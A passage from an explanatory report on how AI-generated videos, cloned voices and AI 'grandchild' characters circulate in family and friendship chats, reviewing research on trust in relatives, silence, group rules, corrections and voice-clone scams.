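# How AI-generated media spreads through family and friendship networks

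## Private chats, close ties and AI-made media

Synthetic media are images, sound recordings and videos made wholly or partly with artificial intelligence (AI). People come across them in public feeds on services such as TikTok, Facebook and X, and in private chats with relatives and friends. These chats are a large part of online life. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, reports having three billion users. More than 60% of UK adults use it regularly, according to Chadwick in *Misinformation Rules!?*, a 2023 summary of research on how the British public handles false information in messaging apps.

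A common worry is that AI-made fakes are more dangerous in private chats with family and friends than on public platforms, because they come from a relative, people don't like to object, and no company can see them. This worry involves two questions. The first is whether private messaging between people who know each other is a distinct channel for AI-made deception, and the second is whether deception is harder to deal with there than on a public platform.

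### What counts as AI-made

The words "wholly or partly" mean that genuine footage of a politician with a cloned voice laid over it is also synthetic media. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (October 2026) sorts fact-checked videos by where the suspected AI element lay, which was in the picture in 26 cases and in the sound in 21.

A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by cropping, re-editing or adding a false caption. *Image Generation Models* (2026) recounts Britt Paris and Joan Donovan's argument that AI images are a more computationally intensive version of older cutting and re-staging tools, and that cheapfakes already do significant damage. AI-made and recycled footage also circulate side by side. In *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement*, Vargas (2026) described this mixture in disaster videos from Venezuela and China. Someone watching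 on a phone may see no difference between footage of an old flood with a new date and footage of a flood that never happened. Most studies of messaging apps counted false content in general, so their counts can't be used to tell how much of it was AI-made.

Not all AI-made media is meant to deceive. The News International's *Grandparents are turning kids' photos into AI art* (2026) includes a mother whose relatives cheerfully sent her AI-made pictures of her toddlers riding the Polar Express, with their faces subtly altered. The parents in such stories object on privacy grounds, and presumably nobody thinks the train ride happened. Any count of AI-made items in family chats will include pictures like these along with the fakes.

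### How a family chat differs from a public feed

A close tie is someone a person knows well and deals with often, such as a relative or friend. Private messaging means one-to-one and group chats on services with no public feed. Much private messaging is between close ties. Chadwick describes WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger as services people use mainly with family, friends, fellow parents, co-workers and neighbours.

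On a feed, ranking software chooses what each person sees, largely by predicting what will hold their attention. A chat has no such software. Messages appear in the order people send them, and a clip reaches a family group only when a member shares it. No software pushes fakes to the family, but any fake that arrives has, in effect, a relative's endorsement.

In a private chat, recipients know the sender, whereas the author of a post on a feed is often a stranger. People can easily overrate this familiarity, because they can know that an uncle sent a video without knowing who made it, and the uncle may not know either. With a stranger's post, a suspicious viewer can at least inspect the account.

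Fakes are also easier to challenge in public posts than in private chats. A public post can reach any number of people, and any of them can reply that the shadows are wrong. Outsiders can also report it to the company. When the UK consumer group Which? found unlabelled fake videos on Meta's public platforms, it passed them to Meta, which said it had removed them. In a family chat of nine people, only those nine can spot a fake and speak up.

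Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipients' devices read a message. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* explains that the phone locks each message before sending it, that only the people in the chat hold the keys, and that the keys change with every message. WhatsApp finished building this in 2016. Private chats are not always end-to-end encrypted, though. Chakravarti's *Closed Networks, Open Risks*, a commentary for the think tank ORF America, lists Telegram and Discord among encrypted apps with WhatsApp and Signal, but Telegram's ordinary chats and Discord's text messages have no end-to-end encryption. Those companies could read a family's messages, but family members would trust each other just as much.

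### Where the line blurs

Some private chats are much larger than a group of nine relatives. WhatsApp's *Communities Now Available!* (2022) announced a higher limit of 1,024 people per group, along with a feature for combining several groups, such as all the classes of a school. In November 2026 WhatsApp began raising the limit again, to 1,500, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026). A community's announcement group can hold 2,000. Members can also share past messages with newcomers, so a clip may reach people who were not in the group when someone posted it. Nobody has 1,500 close ties, so a group that large extends beyond any member's family and close friends. It is private in the technical sense, but its audience can be as large as a small newspaper's.

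The administrator of a WhatsApp group can create an invitation link and publish it anywhere. In groups that businesses set up through Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform*, anyone who clicks the link joins without approval by default. Researchers can use published links too, which makes open groups far easier to study than family groups, so findings about "WhatsApp groups" may not apply to families.

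Channels are the part of WhatsApp most like a public page, though they sit in the same app as the family chat. WhatsApp introduced them in June 2023 as a one-way broadcast tool with a searchable directory and, by default, no end-to-end encryption. Followers cannot see one another's phone numbers. EU law also treats channels differently from private chats. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) calls WhatsApp a "hybrid service". Channels had passed 45 million EU users and so came under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which obliges Meta to assess and reduce risks such as electoral manipulation. The Act explicitly excludes private messaging. Labelling has also started in channels. Agarwal's *WhatsApp is making it easier for channel admins to label AI-generated posts* (2026) reported a test of a label that admins can use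 to flag AI-made photos and videos.

People switch between public and interpersonal settings all day, so Chadwick treats messaging as a mixture of the two. The thesis about close ties applies only to private messaging between people who know each other. Researchers may learn a lot about encryption from a political group of 900 strangers, but very little about family ties.

### One clip, from a video app to a family group

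The Quint, an Indian news site, runs a tipline where people can send suspicious messages and get a fact-check back. In one week's round-up, its fact-checkers listed several viral AI-made videos, including one of a ship apparently sinking at sea and one of a man making a statue of Donald Trump out of leaves. Most of the videos had come in through the tipline on WhatsApp. The family in the following example is invented, but every step is possible in the apps.

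Someone generates the ship video and posts it on a public video app. Viewers there can see the account's name, the caption, the date, the comments and sometimes a label marking the clip as AI-made. They can also see the account's earlier uploads, and a long row of improbable disasters would be a hint that the clip is fake. Ranking software shows the video to a man who has never heard of the account but watched several storm videos last week.

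He wants to share the video with his family. If he sends a link, relatives who tap it land on the original post, with its comments and any label still there. If he saves the video and sends the file, it plays inside the chat without the original post, comments or label. Chadwick writes more generally that items moving from public spaces into chats can lose the cues to their source, purpose and date. The file may still contain provenance data, which is information attached to or hidden in a file that records how it was made. This helps the family only if the data survive the saving and resending and the messaging app displays them.

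A joke can turn into a claim at this step. Novak (2026), in *This Is the Kind of Video Your Mom Will See*, described an AI-made clip of a young man riding an elephant through physically impossible stunts. An X user posted it in August 2026 with the caption "Boomers gonna be praising Jesus over this one." The caption makes the clip a joke about gullible people, and that joke is lost if someone shares the clip without it.

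The ship appears in the fourteen-member family group under the uncle's name, with the comment "Praying for them." WhatsApp delivers the file to every member but cannot view it. A niece thinks the waves look odd. She can say so in the group, message her uncle privately, or scroll on.

An aunt, meanwhile, forwards the video to her old school class. Forwarding copies a message into another chat in a couple of taps, within limits that WhatsApp has tightened over the years. The class can see that the aunt forwarded the video but not who sent it to her, so the uncle's role is hidden from them. If three classmates forward it again, a cascade begins to form, meaning a branching chain of transmissions of the same item.

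One classmate sends the video to the tipline. The fact-checkers run it through detection tools, conclude that AI made it and reply to her. She is the only person in the chain who knows. For the uncle to find out, she would have to post the answer to the class, the aunt would have to notice it and tell the family, and somebody there would have to be willing to bring up the ship again.

### Six claims

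The worry about private chats is really six separate claims, and some could be true while others are false.

1. Close ties lend belief: people find a video more credible because a relative sent it. Chadwick's interviewees in small groups located trustworthiness in the members themselves, more than in whether a piece of information checked out elsewhere. But the effect could run the other way, since most families know which cousin forwards nonsense.

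2. Recipients stay silent. The niece sees the problem and says nothing, and the others take the silence for agreement. Close ties might instead make it easier to speak, because a family will usually survive a remark about a ship.

3. Older relatives are more exposed. Novak calls the idea that older people cannot tell AI imagery from real imagery a stereotype, "fairly or not". "Exposed" can mean that they receive more of it, recognise less of it or pass more of it on, and each of these needs its own evidence.

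4. Platforms cannot see. For the content of encrypted chats this is true by design. What follows from it is less clear, given that Meta could see every one of the unlabelled videos that Which? found on its public platforms.

5. AI-made content is common in private chats. If it is rare there, the first four claims describe a weakness that AI fakes seldom exploit.

6. Chains reach far. A fake that stops after two family groups harms few people, however firmly they believe it. Direction matters here too. Chakravarti writes that false claims often start in closed networks and then percolate to open platforms, while Chadwick finds that what people share in chats has often come from the public world. Both can happen. But if the second route dominates, much of the private problem begins on public platforms, where companies can act on it.

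### Distinct, and harder for whom

Private messaging is a distinct channel if people are more or less likely to believe or challenge the same video there, or if they pass it on differently. That alone does not make it harder to deal with. A family chat with one sceptical, outspoken relative may be a better place to encounter a fake than a social media feed. A cloned voice good enough to fool anyone is hard to deal with on any channel, so private messaging adds little to the difficulty.

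How hard it is to deal with AI-made media in a private chat also depends on who is trying. The recipient cannot see public comments or the account's history, but can ask the sender where the file came from and get an answer, which strangers on a feed seldom give. The company running the service cannot read the message, but it knows which phone numbers belong to which group and controls the app's design, including how easily messages can be forwarded. Fact-checkers probably have the most difficulty, since they see only what people send them, cannot tell how many other chats contain the same file, and cannot attach their verdict to it.

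Researchers have no public archive of private chats to search. They can join open groups, but these are not families. They can also rely on data donation, in which consenting users hand over chats from their own phones, stripped of personal details. Or they can ask people, as Chadwick's team did. It interviewed 102 members of the UK public over 16 months in 2021 and 2022, invited them to upload examples of misinformation through a phone app, and based *Misinformation Rules!?* on the 33 who talked about setting rules for their groups. Those interviews are good evidence of how families and neighbours treat a doubtful message. But they mostly predate cheap and convincing AI video, so applying them to the sinking ship means assuming that people treat a synthetic fake much as they treated older kinds.

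## Whether people believe a message because a relative sent it

When the uncle's video of a sinking ship reaches the family group, his niece can trust him, and she can trust the video's apparent source, such as a news channel whose logo appears in the corner. She may trust one but not the other. *The trustworthiness of peers and public discourse* (Lawson, Chadwick and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a statistic from The Guardian that arrives on WhatsApp from a nephew whom the recipient considers unreliable. The recipient may reject the statistic because of the nephew or accept it because of The Guardian.

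The worry about family chats is that people will believe a message because a relative sent it. Much of the evidence is about trust in where the message appears to have originated, and people who cite it don't always notice the difference.

### What the argument assumes

A close relationship makes a message more believable only if several things are true at once. If an uncle sends his niece a video of a ship sinking, she has to trust his judgment of videos, which is different from trusting him in other ways. Her trust has to extend to a clip that he didn't film and may have watched for only a few seconds. It also has to outweigh any evidence against the clip, such as odd-looking waves or the absence of news about a lost ship.

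Even if people believe a video because a relative sent it, that would not show that private chats make a difference. An uncle can post the same video on Facebook under his own name, and his relatives will see it there too. If they believe him just as much on Facebook, then close ties matter but the private channel adds nothing. To show that the chat itself has an effect, researchers would need to have the same relative share the same clip both ways and compare the results.

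Trusting relatives can be reasonable. Suppose an aunt forwards 30 of every 100 genuine videos she sees and 10 of every 100 fakes (the numbers are invented). If her nephew thought a video equally likely to be real or fake, he should move to odds of 3 to 1 in favour of real once she forwards it, because she is three times as likely to pass on a real one. Now suppose AI fakes become good enough to fool her, and she forwards 30 of every 100 of those too. Her forwarding no longer carries any information about whether a video is genuine, so his odds should stay at 1 to 1. But he may well carry on at 3 to 1, because for years she could tell the difference.

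I think the strongest reason to expect AI to change anything here is that families may be slow to revise their opinions of one another. Testing this conjecture would mean following the same families for several years.

### Changing the sender and keeping the content

The direct test is to show everyone the same item and change only who sent it. The best-known example is "Who shared it?", published in 2017 by the Media Insight Project, a joint venture of the American Press Institute and the Associated Press-NORC polling centre. In late 2016, the researchers showed 1,489 US adults a simulated Facebook post linking to an article about diabetes. The sharer was one of eight public figures who often talk about health, including Oprah Winfrey and the Surgeon General. Participants had already said which of these people they trusted, and the researchers randomly gave half of them a sharer they trusted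 and half a sharer they didn't. They also labelled the article as coming from either the Associated Press or DailyNewsReview.com, an outlet they had made up.

Half of the participants who saw the article shared by someone they trusted thought it got its facts right, against 34% of those who saw it shared by someone they distrusted. The sharer mattered more than the outlet, since 49% thought the facts were right when a trusted person shared the article from an invented outlet, against 32% when a distrusted person shared it from the AP. Afterwards, about half the participants could remember who had shared the post, but only about two in ten could name the outlet. In an earlier survey by the same project, however, more Facebook news readers said that trust in the original source affected them a lot (66%) than said the same of trust in the person sharing (48%).

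None of the sharers in the study was a relative, and participants had never met sharers such as Oprah Winfrey. The study left out ordinary Facebook friends, "like your uncle or college buddy", according to Dawn's news report *Sharers rather than authors more important on social media*.

The design also lacked a neutral sharer, so the 16-point gap between trusted and distrusted sharers doesn't show whether trust raised belief, distrust lowered it, or both. The results for news outlets hint that distrust may have the larger effect. Among people who trusted the AP, 47% thought the AP version got its facts right, compared with 42% for the invented outlet and 34% among people who distrusted the AP. If relatives work the same way, a message loses more belief when a distrusted relative shares it than it gains when a trusted one does. One member of the project's focus groups said, "If I have a friend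 that's a creep I might not believe it."

Shorenstein Center researchers studied how people respond to fact-checkers' corrections sent through messaging apps, and found that recipients re-shared corrections from a family member or close friend more than those from an acquaintance. This is the relevant comparison, but people can re-share a message without believing it, and may pass on an aunt's message partly to please her. The messages were also true, which suggests that close ties may help corrections spread as well as fakes.

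### A false BBC label in a WhatsApp chat

In 2018 a video of a nuclear war breaking out between Russia and NATO spread on WhatsApp. It had the BBC's logo and graphics, and an actor playing a journalist in a studio much like the BBC's. A company had made it to see how its clients would react to a disaster, and posted it on YouTube with a notice that it was fiction. The copies on WhatsApp lacked the notice. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode as an example of deceptive source misattribution, which means attaching a trusted organisation's name to something false. The viral copies were cheapfakes, and the same clip spread again four years later.

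Vaccari and colleagues tested the effect of such a label on 2,580 UK WhatsApp users in May and June 2023. They preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant saw one mock-up of a WhatsApp chat that began with "Came across this just now. Worth thinking about." followed by a claim about climate change or voter identification. The false climate claim was that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, and the true one was that it would do so by 0.1 to 0.2°C. Half the messages carried the BBC News logo, the BBC's web address and a link.

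Participants then rated the message from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true"), with 2 meaning "not sure". They also rated, from 0 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely"), how likely they were to forward it or to ask the sender for more information. The averages were:

| Message | Believed true | Would forward | Would ask the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, BBC label | 2.01 | 0.85 | 1.49 |
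| False, BBC label | 1.89 | 0.87 | 1.61 |
| True, no source | 1.84 | 0.81 | 1.79 |
| False, no source | 1.65 | 0.73 | 1.78 |

People believed a false message with the BBC label as much as a true message without it. The label seems to have raised belief in true and false messages by roughly the same amount, which still helps whoever made the fake. The gap in belief between true and false messages was 0.13 with the label and 0.19 without, and Vaccari and colleagues found no reliable difference between those two gaps. Their results therefore don't support their stronger claim that the label disrupts people's discernment, meaning how much more they believe true items than false ones.

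The effects were also small. The label explained less than 1% of the variation in belief, and in every condition the average person was close to "not sure" and would "probably not" forward the message. For families, the most important effect may be that the BBC label made people less inclined to question the sender, since being able to do so is the recipient's main advantage in a chat.

The messages in the experiment were text with a logo, which anyone with an image editor could make. Generative AI can also produce a newsreader and a studio. An AI-generated news bulletin would presumably work at least as well as a logo, though the experiment did not include one.

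The researchers also asked participants to imagine that the message came from a family member, a friend or an acquaintance, in a one-to-one chat, a small group or a large one. The BBC label had much the same effect in every case, so people still cared where the story seemed to come from when they imagined that a relative had sent it. The published article leaves the question of whether people believed family members more than acquaintances to its supplementary file. That comparison would be a weak test anyway, because the researchers blurred the sender's name and picture, and an imaginary relative, unlike a real one, has no record of good or bad forwards.

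Earlier work that Vaccari and colleagues review also suggests that a message's apparent origin matters a good deal. Munger and colleagues showed people in Mexico and Colombia mock-ups of WhatsApp messages containing false news, and people believed a story more when the message linked to the outlet that had published it. Van der Meer and Jin found in 2020 that people were more likely to believe public health messages from established news organisations than from friends, the opposite of what the argument from close ties predicts.

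### How people size up their relatives

Interviews supply the family history that experiments leave out. Lawson and colleagues, including Chadwick, apparently used the same 102 interviews as *Misinformation Rules!?*, this time to study how people judged numbers that arrived in their chats. They interviewed 80 of the 102 people again. Much of the discussion was about Covid-19, and none was about AI-made media.

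The interviewees considered a relative's motives before deciding whether to believe a number the relative had sent. Christine, 59, received a message from her sister-in-law saying that Covid cases were high only because of so much testing. She attributed it to her sister-in-law's politics and habit of sharing slanted figures. Anish's cousin shared an article saying that only two Indian states were still reporting cases, one of them Kerala, the family's home state. Anish doubted the article at once because he knew his cousin opposed the Communist party, which had just won re-election in Kerala. Renée did not believe her own son when he sent her a conspiracy theory about overpriced cabinets.

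They also judged competence. Lydia had a friend who worked as a doctor on a Covid ward, and recalled thinking, "well she's a doctor, I'm gonna trust her". By the second interview the friend had left the ward, but Lydia still trusted her, now on pollution and climate change as well. Denisse's large family group was full of unsupported claims. When she saw one, she would privately ask her father, whom she considered very rational.

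A family has both trusted and distrusted senders, and its members know fairly well which is which. Christine would probably doubt a fake from her sister-in-law, but Lydia could easily believe one from her friend, especially on a subject far from medicine, where the friend's training would not help her spot it.

These interviews probably make people look more careful than they are, because people can only report the falsehoods they have recognized. The 24 people whom Lawson and colleagues discuss by name also had slightly better digital skills than the full group.

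### Family groups and groups of strangers

If relatives' messages were a major source of false beliefs, people who talk a lot in family groups should come to hold more false beliefs over time. In *Don't talk to strangers?*, Rossini and Kalogeropoulos (2023) looked for this pattern in Brazil, surveying 2,010 internet users in July 2020 and 1,378 of them again about six weeks later. Each time, they counted how many of ten false statements each person believed, such as that 5G helps to transmit the coronavirus. About two thirds believed at least one. Between the surveys, 29.5% of people came to believe more of the statements and 28.5% came to believe fewer.

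Talking about Covid-19 in WhatsApp groups with close friends and family was not significantly linked to believing more falsehoods over time, but talking about it in groups with people one doesn't know personally was. The coefficient for the latter was 0.25, or a quarter of one extra false belief if it is in the units of the ten-statement scale. This modest link held after the researchers controlled for ideology, support for President Jair Bolsonaro and people's beliefs in the first survey, and it was stronger among Bolsonaro's supporters. Using WhatsApp for news made no significant difference in the sample as a whole.

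In *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation*, Kalogeropoulos and Rossini (2025) used two nationally representative Brazilian surveys and found that members of groups without any close ties saw, believed and shared more misinformation. Discussing current affairs in close-tie groups, or chatting often one-to-one, was associated with only a few of the things they measured.

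People choose their groups, so the data don't establish that strangers mislead people and families don't. Someone who already distrusts the health authorities may look for a group of strangers who agree, and Rossini and Kalogeropoulos suggest that people join such groups to find like-minded company. Controlling for earlier beliefs only partly solves this problem, because two people who believed the same two falsehoods in July may already have been changing their beliefs in different ways. The researchers decline to make causal claims from the data, though parts of their discussion read as causal.

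About 79% of the sample had discussed the pandemic in groups with friends and family, and 31% had done so with strangers. Being in a family group is therefore a weak clue to what a person is like, while choosing to join a group of strangers to talk about a virus may be a strong one.

Another reason the Brazilian results don't settle whether people believe relatives more is that the number of false beliefs depends on both how many false messages people receive and how often they believe them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman receives two false messages from relatives in a month and believes half of them, while she receives twenty from strangers and believes a fifth. She ends the month with one false belief from her family and four from strangers, even though she is much more likely to believe a message from her family. The surveys measure where false beliefs accumulate, so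 they are good evidence against the idea that family chats are the main place where that happens, but weak evidence about how people treat any single message from a relative.

### What the usual citations measure

Writers on messaging apps often state as fact that people believe private messages more because trusted contacts send them, but most of the studies they could cite for this measured something else.

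Chadwick's interviewees explained their own behaviour when they talked about trust in small groups, but the interviewers did not show them the same claim from a relative and from a stranger. Kuru, Campbell and colleagues, in *Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups*, surveyed 3,664 WhatsApp users in three countries and examined trust among group members, but as a predictor of how risky people find misinformation and whether they correct it. *The Public Sphere in Private Spaces*, a study of 88,606 messages from 349 American adults, describes private messaging as a place where relationships shape people's judgements of credibility, but its main figures are about what the participants received. In Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp Misinformation and Latino Political Discourse in the U.S*, Latino interviewees name chats with their closest friends and family as the main channel through which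 they meet false claims, but people may not believe the false claims they receive.

The Media Insight Project's report on the 2017 experiment and Sterrett and colleagues' 2019 article "Who shared it?", which academic reviews tend to cite, probably describe the same experiment, since the article's author list matches the project's research team. Counting them as two findings would then count one experiment twice. The experiment also did not test messages from relatives.

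It is still plausible that people are more likely to believe a message because a relative sent it, and the interviews support a version of this claim for relatives with a good reputation. But the claim is repeated often, and the evidence that it holds generally for false messages from real relatives in private chats is much more limited than that repetition suggests.

### When the relative is the fake

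The uncle in the ship example is real and only the video is fake, but a scammer can also impersonate a relative. He takes a recording of someone's speech, often from a public video, and uses software to copy the voice and make it say whatever he wants. He then rings the person's mother, plays her a few sentences about a car accident or an arrest, and asks her to send money at once and keep it secret. He can fake a face in a similar way on a video call. Some scammers don't use AI and just text "Mum, I've lost my phone" from an unknown number.

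The argument from close ties applies fully when a caller impersonates a woman's son. Her love for him is enough to make her vulnerable, whether or not she trusts his judgement about videos. Since she has no doubts about him, she is protected only if she notices that the caller is someone else.

Official figures don't show how much money scammers make by cloning relatives' voices. The US Federal Trade Commission put reported losses to impostor scams at $2.95 billion for 2024. That total includes people posing as banks, government offices and technical support staff, and it doesn't separate cloned voices from human imitations. It also leaves out losses that victims were too embarrassed to report.

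The simplest check is for the mother to hang up and call the number she already has for her son. A scammer can fake the number on her screen but usually cannot answer a call she makes to her son's real phone. The check can fail if the son doesn't pick up, so scammers often say that his phone is broken or that the police have it. It can also fail inside a messaging app if the scammer has taken over the son's account and answers her messages himself. End-to-end encryption does not prevent this, because it does not verify who is using the account. It is safer to call the son another way, or to call someone who is likely to be with him.

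A safe word is a phrase that a family agrees on in advance and asks for when a call seems strange. The FBI recommended using one in December 2024. It works because a voice clone copies how a person sounds but not what they know. The phrase should not be something that can be found on social media, such as a pet's name, and the family should agree on it in person and keep it out of their chats. The person receiving the call must ask for the phrase and not supply it. This is hard to remember when a voice that sounds like one's child is crying on the line.

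Phoning the uncle or asking him for the safe word would not have shown that the ship video was fake, because he had sent it himself.

### Synthetic grandchildren

In a third arrangement, AI-generated characters on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kuaishou speak to older viewers as if they were family, calling them "grandma", "mom" or "brother" and offering them affection. *Understanding Older Adults’ Experiences of Support, Concerns, and Risks* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes a family member in a Chinese news story whose 79-year-old grandmother watched a chubby AI-made boy every day and laughed each time he called out to her. The family member complained of having "fallen out of favor".

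Song and colleagues analysed 224 popular videos in which AI-made characters act as the viewer's relatives, and interviewed 16 older adults in mainland China. The characters look and speak like family members, and viewers play along by responding as if to a relative. The interviewees knew that the characters were AI-made but still described comfort, companionship and affection. Some said that the characters filled a gap when their own children or grandchildren were absent. The interviewees also worried that the characters might displace real relationships, and that they might become attached to something that did not return their feelings.

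All 16 interviewees knew the boy was AI-generated, so deception does not explain why they watch, and an AI label would have told them nothing new. A label might matter to other viewers, since some may mistake the boy for a real child and this group included no one who did. Chinese media have also warned of financial fraud, and a character who has called a woman "grandma" every morning for months could sell her something more easily than a stranger could.

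These characters use family terms, but they reach people through public video apps rather than through messages from relatives. Ranking software on those apps can show them to millions of viewers, and the companies can see every clip. Song and colleagues did not compare them with AI characters who play no family role, so it remains unclear how much the word "grandma" adds to the effect of a friendly face that appears every day.

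## Why people do not correct relatives, and what happens when they do

When a real relative sends a fake video, the family's best protection is a member who notices and says so. Researchers who have looked inside private groups found almost nobody doing this. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) collected messages donated by 180 people: young men in an Indian village, Indonesian university students and a more mixed set of Colombians. Their 401 groups contained 275 false messages that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times". Group members corrected one or two of them (it is unclear from the paper whether India and Indonesia had one correction each or one between them), although fact-checkers had already debunked 97. In Indonesia, students forwarded a story about a student who died after eating chocolate on top of instant noodles,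 and nobody in the groups corrected it, even though a government agency had declared it false.

The count probably misses some corrections. The people who coded the messages saw only the ten messages before and after each one, so they would have missed a reply the next morning or a private word with the sender. Also, most of the groups weren't family groups, and the donation tool left out any group with fewer than six members. But even if the true number of corrections were ten times higher, members would have left more than nine in ten false messages uncorrected.

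### Why it is easier to say nothing

The fullest account of this silence is *Covid Vaccines and Online Personal Messaging* (Chadwick, Vaccari and Hall, 2022), which used the 102 interviews from the British project behind *Misinformation Rules!?* to study how people reacted to false claims about vaccines. One interviewee, Julia, set up a WhatsApp group to plan her child's birthday party. A friend who believes that fruit juices prevent cancer posted messages there telling everyone not to get vaccinated. Julia disagreed and thought the others did too, but nobody answered, and they carried on discussing the time of the party and whether to bring wine.

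Julia said that she found this easier on WhatsApp than in person, where the friend would be waiting for a reply. In a chat, she could leave the message for a few hours until the subject had cooled, then write "Oh, by the way" and change the topic.

Objecting can also be harder in a chat. Diana, 64, said that a smile or a joking tone can defuse a disagreement, but a typed message can't. Sandra, also 64, has a friend who thinks the government is trying to control everyone. She might contradict the friend face to face but wouldn't in the group, where others would see and might think worse of her friend. But Adam, 60, thought WhatsApp was a good place to argue with unvaccinated relatives because writing kept emotions down. He set out the facts, they replied with things they had read, and they agreed to disagree.

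Chadwick and colleagues call messaging "hybrid public-interpersonal communication". A claim about vaccines comes from news and politics, where people expect argument, but it arrives in a chat they use to talk about birthdays and grandchildren, so they respond with the tact they owe the sender. Richard, in his fifties, blamed his friends' beliefs on Donald Trump and media "hype", but he said "Just get me a beer" and didn't think it was his place to change their minds.

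People also stay silent in groups whose members aren't close. Bella belonged to a WhatsApp group of about 30 mothers from her children's school, and when one of them posted something "really anti-vaccine", the response was what she called "radio silence". She didn't know most of the members' views, and she doubted that she knew enough about vaccines to argue. Instead, she privately messaged a friend from the group, "hey, that's not right—is it!?" Chadwick and colleagues call this "gauging and scaling", which means taking a doubt from a large group to a smaller one or a one-to-one chat, and sometimes back again. Bella found support this way, but the rest of the group never saw her objection.

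*What explains the spread of misinformation in online personal messaging networks?* (Chadwick, Vaccari and Hall, 2023), the peer-reviewed article from the same interviews, concludes that a norm of conflict avoidance is "particularly powerful" on messaging apps. But many of the people it quotes sound less afraid of a row than convinced that arguing is useless. Branwen, whose aunt and uncle think Covid is a conspiracy, asked, "what's the point?" David compared arguing with such people to "playing chess with a pigeon". Encouraging corrections therefore means giving people who fear a row a gentle way to object, and giving people who think objecting is futile some evidence that it works.

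Respect for elders adds to the pressure in South Africa and Kenya, where people regard correcting a relative or fellow churchgoer as impolite or disrespectful, according to Udupa and Wasserman's (2025) introduction to the essay collection *WhatsApp in the World*. A niece in such a family would have more to lose by questioning her uncle's ship video than Julia had by questioning her friend. But a ship is a much less touchy subject than vaccines, which most of the British interviews were about.

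### What silence tells everyone else

Jenny, a retired Londoner, loves the photos of her grandchildren in her extended family's WhatsApp group. Her nephews and nieces also post warnings there linking 5G phones to Covid, and she scrolls past them. Chadwick and colleagues argue that other members may take such silence as acceptance, and so feel freer to pass the claim on and less obliged to challenge it.

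This is plausible, but the interviewees were describing their own silence, and the researchers didn't test what onlookers concluded from it. In Julia's group the silence seems to have meant disapproval, at least to her. People may use a group's reactions as evidence. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, quote an Indian interviewee who forwards messages to a Hindu group without being sure of them: "if many people like it, I come to know it is true." Treating silence as evidence in this way is a mistake, because members of the donated groups said nothing about roughly 99% of the false messages. The lack of an objection was therefore almost no evidence that a message was true.

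The best-known theory of such silences is the spiral of silence, which the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people fear isolation and watch for signs of which opinions are gaining support. Those who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their opinion look rarer than it is, so even more people who share it stop voicing it.

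The theory fits one group in the British interviews well. Georgios, in his late forties, said that old university friends who were worried about the vaccine stayed "in the background" of the group chat because they knew that others might challenge them. In Julia's group, the person with the unpopular opinion spoke up and the majority kept quiet, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Bella was probably in the majority without knowing it, since most British people supported vaccination. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when the members of a group privately reject something but each assumes that the others accept it. Bella might have spoken if she had known that most of the mothers agreed with her, but Julia already thought the others agreed with her and still said nothing.

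### Rules for the group

A group rule, such as "no forwards unless you know where they came from", gives members a way to object without criticising anyone personally. Chadwick reports that some of the interviewees who talked about rules wanted to keep falsehoods out, while others wanted to prevent rows or keep the group to its purpose. The rules also varied in formality.

Some groups made rules when they formed, which Chadwick calls a "founding moment". Others made them later, when a particular message prompted members to discuss what belonged in the chat. Chadwick thinks these discussions are useful in themselves because they get people into the habit of being watchful. But a rule can also keep out corrections along with rumours. Denisse, a 27-year-old Londoner, said her group agreed to stop talking about Covid altogether because it was causing tension.

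In small, close groups, people turned to rules because they found it emotionally hard to challenge falsehoods from friends and relatives. In larger groups of neighbours or colleagues, rules spared members repeated confrontations, but members could come to see the rules as someone else's job and pay less attention. Chadwick calls this a delegation effect.

A family chat has usually existed for years, so the chance to set rules at the start has passed. If the family adopts a rule the week after the ship video, everyone will know that it is about the uncle. Someone also has to enforce it, and reminding an uncle of a rule is only a little easier than telling him he is wrong. Chadwick's evidence comes from people describing their own groups, with no comparison to similar groups without rules, so it can't show how much false material the rules kept out.

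### Corrections from people one knows

Once someone has sent a correction, close ties may help it spread further. The main evidence is the Shorenstein Center's experiment on re-sharing, which *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020) describes in detail. *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues, 2022) appears to report the same experiment.

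The researchers recruited 5,696 mobile internet users in India, Pakistan and Nigeria. Each participant gave the first name of a close friend or relative, or of a casual acquaintance, who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with them about politics. They then saw a false story that suited their party, followed by a message debunking it, and imagined that the named person had sent the debunking message. In all three countries, participants said they were more likely to pass on the message if it came from a close friend or relative. Political agreement had a similar effect, and the two effects added up, so participants were most likely to pass on a message from someone close who shared their politics.

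This result has several limits. The effect of being randomly assigned a close tie appeared only among the half of participants who passed the attention checks. Closeness also made no difference when people didn't believe the debunk. And participants reported what they would do with a message from an imagined sender, which is easier than posting a correction in a family group.

The study's clearest result on belief was that voice messages changed more minds than text or images in India and Pakistan. Voice messages are also easy for relatives to use, since they may already send them several times a day. But the participants hadn't posted the false story themselves, so they had no pride at stake when they were corrected, as a relative who had posted it would.

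### "I don't think that's true, bro"

In June 2019, Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard showed about 5,100 Indian participants invented WhatsApp group chats in which one user posted a rumour and, in most versions, another corrected it. Some corrections cited the Election Commission or a fact-checking site, while others were only something like "I don't think that's true, bro". Corrections substantially reduced belief in the false claims, and citing a source made them more effective in only a minority of cases (*I Don't Think That's True, Bro!*, 2023).

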